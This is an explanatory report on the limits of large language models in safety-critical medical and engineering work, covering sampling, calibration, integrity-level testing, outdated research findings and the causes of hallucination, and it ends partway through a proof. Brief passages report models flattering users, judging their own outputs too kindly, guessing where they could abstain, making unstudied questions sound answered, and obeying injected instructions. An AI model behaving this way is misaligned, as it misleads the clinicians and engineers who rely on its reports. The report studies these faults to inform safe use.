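# Limits of large language models for safety-critical work: false statements, numerical errors, omissions and uniform answers

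## What counts as safety-critical work, and how does a language model work?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and then train further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people also use them to summarise documents, write software and operate other programs. Safety-critical work is work in which an error can cause death, injury or serious damage, such as prescribing a drug or running a chemical plant. Researchers and engineers disagree about how much of that work, if any, a model should do. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), a theoretical paper, argues that models cannot be used automatically in safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as guardrails, a knowledge base and human control. Some critics want a moratorium on commercial release until the systems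 meet safety standards, and a column in Communications of the ACM endorses that demand.

Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the use of "safety" in AI has stretched to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm. The older sense, from safety science, is more useful here. In that sense, a chatbot's rude reply is a safety matter only if it leads to someone getting hurt or something important breaking.

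### Three tasks

The first example is a model that summarises years of a patient's notes, letters and test results in a page that a doctor reads before deciding on treatment. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, warns that it can be catastrophic if a summary leaves out an allergy, and that an invented instruction in a discharge summary can reach the patient before staff spot it.

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm. Engineers do it before they design the protection. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, a sufficiently complete list of hazards often takes expert workshops and several rounds of review, which explains the appeal of a tool that writes one in a minute. Omissions are dangerous because nobody designs protection against a hazard that nobody has listed. The International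 Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which writes technical standards, cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems. In 44% of them, the primary cause was in the specification, which is written before the system is built.

Rob Alexander, a lecturer at the University of York, holds that a hazard list is a by-product and that the value lies in what engineers learn while making it. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) points out that nobody can judge this learning from the document alone. A model could therefore write a respectable list and still leave the engineers knowing less about their machine than if they had made the list in a workshop.

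Checking a reading against a limit looks by far the easiest of the three tasks, and unlike a summary or a hazard list, the answer is either right or wrong. IEC gives the example of a pressure vessel whose valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Ordinary software can make that comparison in one line of code. A model becomes tempting when the reading is on a scanned log sheet or is given in kilopascals (2.6 bar is 260 kPa), or when the limit depends on a clause in a manual.

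### Advice, drafting and autonomous action

The same output can be more or less dangerous depending on how a person reviews it, if at all, before it affects a patient or a machine. When a model gives advice, a person asks a question, weighs the reply and decides what to do. When a model drafts a document, such as a summary or a hazard list, a person checks it and takes responsibility for it. When a model acts autonomously, for example by opening a valve in response to a pressure reading, its output takes effect without any check.

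*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of autonomy more finely, using levels modelled on those that carmakers use for automated driving. At the "assisted" level, the model only improves what the user supplies. At the "guided" level, it proposes its own ideas, which a person must approve. At the "supervised" level, it carries out defined tasks, such as writing a set of requirements, while people monitor it, and at the "fully automated" level it acts without oversight. The paper then combines autonomy with impact, meaning how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. It lists summarisation tools among its examples of low risk. That is fair for a summary of design documents, but a summary of a patient's record has a high impact whatever the tool, so it belongs in a stricter class.

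ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), sorts uses of AI by their place in the system. AI can work inside a safety function, as when it decides whether the valve opens. It can control equipment that a conventional safety function guards. Or it can help engineers design a safety function, as with the hazard list. For direct control of safety-critical behaviour, Alexander finds "almost none of the guarantees" that such software depends on, and recommends laboratory research and new standards before anyone tries it. Drafting has less strict requirements, but it still needs a process for finding errors and monitoring them over time. Drafting can also become autonomous action, as when a doctor signs forty summaries without reading them.

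### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a maximum length, as DNV's *Safe responsible and effective use of LLMs* describes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for every later token.

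Picking the next token usually involves chance and is called sampling. For example, if a model has written "The patient is allergic to" and gives "penicillin" a probability of 90%, "latex" 6% and "aspirin" 4% (invented numbers), sampling would produce "latex" in about 6 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature (T) sharpens or flattens these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the probability of "penicillin" rises above 99%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches 0. Two other common settings exclude less probable tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a total of p. None of these settings adds information about the patient's actual allergies, because the probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, given the record in the input and what the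 model learned in training.

Post-training follows the long first stage of next-token prediction. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people prefer, and reward it automatically where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code. Post-training changes the probabilities, often greatly, but the model still generates text one token at a time. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. Many recent models also write out long working before they answer, which they too produce one token at a time.

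Sampling explains most of the variation in a model's answers to a repeated question. Setting the temperature to 0 should make the answers identical, but on most commercial services it does not. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in September 2025. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and so change the last digits of the result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one is chosen, and the two texts differ from that point on. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's account of the same work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. It also reports that software which handles every batch size identically made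 all the runs match, but added roughly a third in overhead.

An operator who needs repeatable answers can have them, but those answers can still be wrong, and they repeat only when the input is exactly the same. Otten and colleagues warn that small changes of wording can alter an output substantially, and two nurses seldom phrase a question the same way. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, illustrates this with a model that recalls some fact 99% of the time. The 1% of failures may occur at random on a single prompt, or they may come from particular phrasings of the question that fail every time. Asking again in the same words helps only if the failures are random.

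### Calibration

A language model would be far easier to use safely if users could tell which of its answers to doubt. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in its answers, about 90% of them are correct, and when it is 60% confident, about 60% are. Perfect calibration means that P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value of c.

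Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets half its limit checks right and attaches 50% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate for a plant to use. With a calibrated model, a hospital could accept the confident answers and send the others to a person, or the model could abstain, that is, decline to answer because of uncertainty. Engineers can calculate confidence from the token probabilities or ask the model to state a figure in words, and the two figures may differ. Calibration is hardest to confirm at high confidence levels, because telling 99.9% from 99% takes a great many answers.

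### How safety engineers set the bar

Safety engineers estimate the risk of a harmful event from its severity and frequency, then compare it with the tolerable risk, which is the level that society accepts in a given context. They do not require that a system never fail. The simplest estimate multiplies severity by frequency, so an event that kills one person and happens once in 10 years carries a risk of 0.1 deaths a year.

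If that is too much, they add a safety function, such as the relief valve on the pressure vessel. In an IEC example, a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces the rate from one death in 10 years to one in about 800, though the accident itself remains just as deadly. The function may fail at most once in every 80 times it is needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, groups these risk-reduction factors into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 1 covers factors from 10 to 100, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to a factor of 100,000 at SIL 4. The pressure-vessel valve needs a factor of 150, which puts it in SIL 2.

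Counting failures per demand, meaning each time equipment has to act, suits equipment that rarely has to act. For a function that has to act more than once a year, or continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour, according to HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits the claim for a single system to no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours.

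HSE assumes much lower reliability for people than for equipment. Where a safety function relies on an operator to act, it typically assumes the operator will fail 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 at best, after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. These figures are for operators responding to plant conditions and do not transfer directly to a doctor reading notes. They do show that how reliable a model must be depends heavily on whether it replaces a person or a relief valve.

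IEC lists "information-based decision support tools where erroneous results affect safety" among the possible applications of its standard. A model that summarises patient records fits that description, though it is not a safety function in the way a relief valve is. Hardware wears out at random, at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails systematically, because of mistakes in its specification or design. IEC concedes that the probability of such failures cannot in general be quantified. The standard therefore prescribes how to develop the software and treats the target as met if the developers comply with every requirement, but nobody develops a language model that way. The draft of the new edition sorts AI software into three classes, roughly by how far established safety methods apply to it. It covers class I, and class II with additional requirements, but for class III it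 offers integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of publication.

### How many trials a claim needs

Without a development process to vouch for the model, testing has to carry much more of the argument, and the arithmetic of testing is unforgiving. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each case. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

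(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, a complication rate above about 3%, but not a lower one.

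A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. A thousand trials are too few, because a model that fails once in 1,000 cases on average has a 37% chance of passing them all. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4,700 trials. The table applies the formula to the integrity levels.

| Level | Risk reduction | Failures per demand | Clean trials needed |
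|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 to 300 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 to 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 to 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 to 300,000 |

Testing for a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of running a single system. The lower rows also take a lot of work to test for a model, because someone has to mark the answers. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check a summary against the record, 3,000 summaries take 500 hours. A program can mark limit checks with almost no effort. Hazard lists may have no complete answer key, so even deciding what to count is difficult. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) sets out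 the field's vocabulary, in which a failure includes any operation "other than as required", so the tester must settle what the task requires before counting failures.

The formula also assumes independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. These conditions are easy to break. Running one question 3,000 times shows how much the model's answers to that question vary, but gives no information about the next patient. Records from a single ward share templates and abbreviations, so 3,000 of them hold less information than 3,000 independent records would. A new version of the model is strictly a new system, so the count starts again from zero.

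Above all, test cases need to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of patients have unusual records, say with two conflicting allergy lists, and the model fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If someone has removed these records from the test set, it will show no failures after 3,000 cases, or after 3 million. The bound of 3/n is valid only for the population that the test cases came from. HSE includes the same condition in its definition of safety integrity, the probability of satisfactory performance "under all stated conditions". Public benchmarks seldom help because, as Otten and colleagues observe, most do not match specific engineering tasks.

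### The faults alleged against models

Research on what models do badly has become a field of its own. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, identified 14,648 papers on the subject from 2022 to early 2025. Reasoning was the most studied weakness, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. The case against using models in safety-critical work draws on a somewhat different list:

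- Hallucination: the output presents as fact a statement that is false or that the source does not support.
- Weak arithmetic: the output contains a wrong sum, unit, dose or comparison.
- Omission: the output lacks a relevant detail that was available or that the task required.
- Homogenisation: answers narrow towards the same few, within one model or across several.
- Bias: the quality or content of the output differs between groups of people without good reason.
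- Toxicity: the output insults, demeans or threatens.

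## Which of the documented weaknesses still hold in current models?

Researchers documented many of these faults in models that developers have since replaced, but the papers still circulate. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) reran the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 22 of the claims (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. Many of the best-known complaints about language models are therefore out of date, though the paper defines "expired" more loosely than the word suggests.

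### What "expired" means

The claims measure different things, such as a rate of error or a difference in how models treat two groups of people. To compare them, Queen and Zou use a relative effect size, e:

e = effect in newer models ÷ effect in the original paper

For each claim, the researchers repeated the original set-up on newer models, fitted a trend line to the results by release date, and read off the value, e, for 30 September 2026. At e = 1 the fault is as strong as in the original paper, and at e = 0 it is gone. A claim has expired if e is 0.2 or less.

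In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and tried to find every work it cited. They found 55% of the citations were fake. If the effect is the share of fake citations, the finding no longer holds once the trend falls to 11%. The best recent models are well below that. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation when Queen and Zou gave them the same prompts. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about their study, puts the leading models at or near zero. Some other models still invent citations.

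| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, fabricating citations, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucination in niche domains, social bias, invented names of software packages, trouble with instructions spread over several turns, jailbreaks, prompt injection |
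| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven random numbers |

Several of the weaknesses that no longer hold would have mattered a great deal in the tasks described earlier. A model that overlooks facts in the middle of a long text is poorly suited to summarising a long patient file, and one that abandons a correct answer when challenged may fail to correct a nurse who has misread a dose. Hallucination in niche domains has lessened but not disappeared, and much safety-critical work is niche, such as treating a rare disease or following the manual for one make of valve. Prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it was only supposed to read, is also still possible.

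The time a fault takes to fade varies widely. The faults that disappeared lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to Губайловский's report on the study in the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Models stopped reasoning too long over simple sums within a month and a half, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. Two years after publication, about 60% of the faults were still visible to some degree.

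### What the verdicts mean for safety

A fault expires when its rate falls to a fifth of the rate in the original paper, but the remaining rate can still be far too high for safety-critical work. A fault that falls from 55% to 11% has expired, yet it still causes about one failure in nine, which misses even the loosest requirement of SIL 1, one failure in ten demands. Reaching one failure in 1,000 would take a 550-fold reduction from 55%. The remaining risk also depends on the original rate. A fault that once affected 2% of answers expires at 0.4%, so expired faults can leave very different amounts of risk.

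The verdicts describe a trend across models, and Queen and Zou note that an expired effect can remain strong in some of them. Suppose 18 of the 20 models had lost a fault completely and the other two still showed it in full, with no trend over time. The average would be 0.1 and the claim would count as expired, but a hospital using one of those two models would still face the full fault. This could easily happen to a hospital that chooses a small model so it can use its own servers and keep patient records on site.

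Not everyone switches to the best model when it comes out. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. The papers predate the newest models, so the figure does not contradict the finding that invented citations have nearly vanished in the best models. It does show how much damage a problem can do, even as it becomes rarer, while people keep using older models or use newer ones carelessly.

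Queen and Zou picked widely cited findings, and some well-known faults, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", are not dangerous. Developers read these papers too and can train models against the failures they report, so well-known faults may well fade faster than obscure ones. Even if the 50 claims were a random sample of everything published, the share that had expired could lie anywhere between roughly 30% and 58%.

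A sample of old claims also cannot include faults that researchers have only just noticed. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) describes one in which a model can tell that a question is unstudied but doesn't say so plainly. Asked directly about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied. In ordinary answers it stated this plainly only 8% of the time, and otherwise made the questions sound partly answered. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a wider gap between what they judged and what they reported. This gap matters when, for example, a doctor asks whether anyone has tested a drug combination and needs a plain answer. A fairly simple fix raised the 8% to 95%, using software to assemble a fixed answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the cited papers.

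Some behaviors that make a model safer can also disappear between versions. In *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, Morton reports a study in which medical disclaimers became much rarer in chatbots' answers between 2022 and 2025. Whether this made the chatbots less safe depends on how often patients acted on the warnings, but a developer can change such behavior without lowering accuracy, so the change may go unnoticed.

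Fixed tests also don't cover many of the claims that models make. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory and checked a random sample of the claims. They could confirm 68.4%, although leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge. The evidence contradicted only about 1% and was not enough to confirm or contradict the remaining 30.5%, which were mostly the kind of claim that no examiner thinks to ask about.

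*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for questions a model gets wrong. It has a model write new questions with verifiable answers, based on those in a benchmark. Some cover new topics and others make small changes to an existing question. The program puts more effort into the areas where failures recur. Starting from MMLU, it found questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong 38% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 47%. Users would meet failures far less often, because the program steers towards them. For a safety engineer, the clusters of failures are more useful than the error rates, since they indicate which kinds of case to test next.

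The strengthened claims matter most to people who test models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs above those of others when human annotators consider them equally good. A hospital that has a model grade its own summaries to save clinicians' time could therefore underestimate the failure rate. An engineer who reveals that they are pleased with a hazard list may get praise instead of criticism. Uneven random numbers are the easiest of the three problems to avoid. Anyone who needs 50 random patient records for an audit should use an ordinary random-number function instead of a chatbot.

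### Why the literature lags behind the models

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, calculated the age of the language models evaluated in 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026. The newest model in each publication had a median age of 474 days, or nearly 16 months, on the day of publication. That median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025 and was 531 in 2026. Among the 2026 publications whose model had a traceable successor, 97% came out after that successor. Gabashvili points out that a successor is not necessarily better at the task in question, so these figures measure how old the evidence is, not how much of it is wrong. In medicine, Kim and colleagues, whom Gabashvili cites, examined 5,343 papers and found a similar median age of 14.2 months, with newer releases already available in 94% of cases.

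Slow peer review explains only part of this. In journal articles with a known submission date, the model was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after the model's successor was released, four in five were also submitted after that release. Preprints tested newer models, with a median age of 218 days. Gabashvili found no significant difference in the delay before submission between studies with human grading and those with automated grading, though the type of grader was known for only 40% of the studies.

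Recent publications still rely on tests of older models. *Large Language Models*, an October 2026 guide for engineers, cites a drop of more than 20% in GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance when the answer moved to a different place in the input, a weakness with long texts that no longer holds. In September 2026 University of Arizona News' *Study* reported "intrinsic limitations" in seven models that gave way under argument, among them GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Turner cites an April 2026 paper in PLOS One, which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. All the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner thinks the study was well designed and objects only to drawing general conclusions about AI from a single old model. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) raises a similar concern about a study of AI therapy that used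 GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

We also cannot assume that a newer model has fixed the problem. The blog post *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario. They named a relevant condition between 34% and 54% of the time, while a control group that could use a search engine did so 55% to 67% of the time. According to the post, GPT-5.4 might do better, but only solid new experiments can show that.

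Sometimes nobody can repeat the old experiment because the developer has retired the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it names were no longer available by 17 August 2026.

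### A new version needs new tests

A failure rate applies only to the model version it was measured on. A hospital that has tested summaries from one version cannot assume the result holds for the next, even if the next scores higher on every public benchmark, because some faults get worse while average performance improves.

Test results for a model are useful only until the model is retired. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025. If a hospital's clinicians had spent 500 hours marking the model's summaries to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, they would have had to spend another 500 hours on its replacement. If the tests took four months, a quarter of the 16 months would have passed before the hospital could use the model.

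The new tests should include every case the old version got wrong and some that it got right, since an update can break something that used to work. They should also include new cases from current records. A search like Huang and colleagues' can suggest where to look for failures, but the failure rate has to be measured on a sample that resembles real use.

None of this works unless the hospital knows which version it is running. Wolfrath and colleagues want papers to give the exact version string, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, just as clinical studies report a drug's lot number. They also warn that a developer may alter a commercial model without changing its name. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) shows how an outsider can check for such changes. This hobby project screened 2,336 questions, kept the 78 that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes got right and sometimes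 wrong, and put them to the model every day. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, well within the noise. With a standard error of 1.8 points, such a test would probably detect a swap to a much weaker model, but it could not detect a rise in dangerous errors from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

For work that must stay reproducible for years, Wolfrath and colleagues prefer models with downloadable weights, which a hospital can archive and keep running unchanged. The hospital's test results then remain valid as long as the patients and the task stay the same, but the archived model also keeps any faults that newer models no longer have.

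## Why do models state false things with confidence?

Current models make fewer false statements than older ones, but their false statements still read like facts. Much of the reason is what developers train a model to predict and how they grade its answers.

### What a hallucination contradicts

A model may contradict the document it was asked to summarise, an error researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. A reviewer can catch such an error using only the source document, but this is much harder when the document is a patient file of several hundred pages.

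An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, so a reviewer needs another source to catch it. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Cossio also distinguishes faithfulness, which means keeping to the source, from factuality, which means being true. A summary can have either without the other. If a clinic letter records ten times the correct dose, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. If a model adds a true remark about side effects that isn't in the notes, the summary is factual but unfaithful, and a doctor may think a colleague observed those effects in this patient.

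An invented source does extra damage because a careful reader would use the reference to check the claim. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, uses references to non-existent articles as its example of the problem. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Queen and Zou found that the best recent models rarely invent citations. However, the causes of hallucination apply to much more than citations.

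### From writing to judging

The most developed explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They show that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, will lead it to produce false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof links writing true statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

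Take all the plausible statements on some subject and sort them into a valid set V and an error set E. For one person's birthday, E contains 364 wrong dates, while V contains the right date and "I don't know". Now make up a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

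error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can fail. First, it can accept a false statement, but only if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The test shows each false statement with only half that probability, so the model produces the accepted statement at least twice as often as the test shows it. Second, the judge can reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. The missing probability goes mostly to false statements, because they far outnumber the true ones.

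For birthdays, |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least 19% minus δ of what it writes will be false.

The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because as long as the two shares differ, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

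δ measures only how closely the model's output matches the training text, so this does not conflict with the case for calibration in safety-critical work. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it predicts text very badly and so has a large δ. A trustworthy model also has to depart from its training text, by admitting ignorance more often than the people who wrote that text.

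### Facts that appear only once

A model that has seen enough text rarely gets spelling or grammar wrong, because both follow patterns. A person's birthday is much harder to judge because it follows no pattern, so nothing the model has learned about other people helps. This partly explains the confident tone of false statements. The wording of a biography or a dosing instruction is also a pattern, and the model reproduces it well even when it has no basis for the date or number inside it.

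For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred only once. If 20 of the last 100 patients in a clinic had a diagnosis that no other patient in the group shared, the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis not seen in those 100 is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the training data gives an estimate of how many the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

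The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability for N training examples, is a little lower:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the lower bound on the error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this setting, so the bound is nearly exact when there is a lot of data. They cite an experiment by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship.

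Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. Safety-critical work often depends on facts that appear rarely, such as a drug interaction described in one case report or the torque setting in one manufacturer's manual. The theory predicts that a model answering from memory will be least accurate on such facts, and the wording of its answer may not show that it is unreliable.

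Rare facts are one cause of false statements, and the way models process text is another. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, because it processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, spelled the word first and counted correctly. Errors in the training text also cause false statements, since a model can learn a popular misconception as readily as a fact.

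Invented references are harder to explain. Authors advertise their papers on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026, a revised version of the argument published in Nature). That is plausible, but it means the singleton bound explains little about one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

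### Why guessing pays

Post-training could largely solve this problem by teaching models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are graded discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. For example, a model that is 30% sure that the maximum dose of a drug is 40 mg scores 0.3 points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains.

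The remedy is to charge for mistakes. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a test can deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and give 0 for an abstention. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The model that is 30% sure now scores

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

on average by guessing, and should abstain. For a model with confidence p, the average score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

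| Confidence required | Deduction for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 30% sure | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The marks deducted for a wrong answer should depend on the harm it would do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. If a wrong dose does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure. Few benchmarks penalise errors nearly this heavily. Of ten influential ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the other, WildBench, a grader marks answers out of ten, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains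 hallucinations.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can mislead, as two small OpenAI models from 2025 show. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would average −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. GPT-5-mini was no less knowledgeable, since it was slightly more accurate when both models were told to guess if unsure.

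In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would therefore leave the safeguard out. The researchers also tested the safeguard with the scoring rule written into each question. Where the rule forbade abstaining, the models picked the better of their two answers. Under these conditions, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every deduction tested for wrong answers.

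The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution. However, it changed the prompts and scoring but not the training, so it cannot show that grading made the models prone to guess in the first place.

The models abstained more when told that errors would lose more points, but not enough. With deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A hospital that adds "answer only if you are 90% sure" to its prompt should expect fewer wrong answers, but should not expect 90% of the answers it still gets to be right.

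### Is hallucination inevitable?

The singleton bound applies to models fresh from pretraining. The theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, covers every model that a computer can run, whatever its design or training. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every input has exactly one correct output, and some computer program could calculate it. The rule that links inputs to correct outputs is the truth function.
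- The model is also a computable function, and it returns an output for every input.
- The model learns about the truth function only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. It may see any finite number of them.
- A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List every model at every stage of training, and list every possible input. Then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

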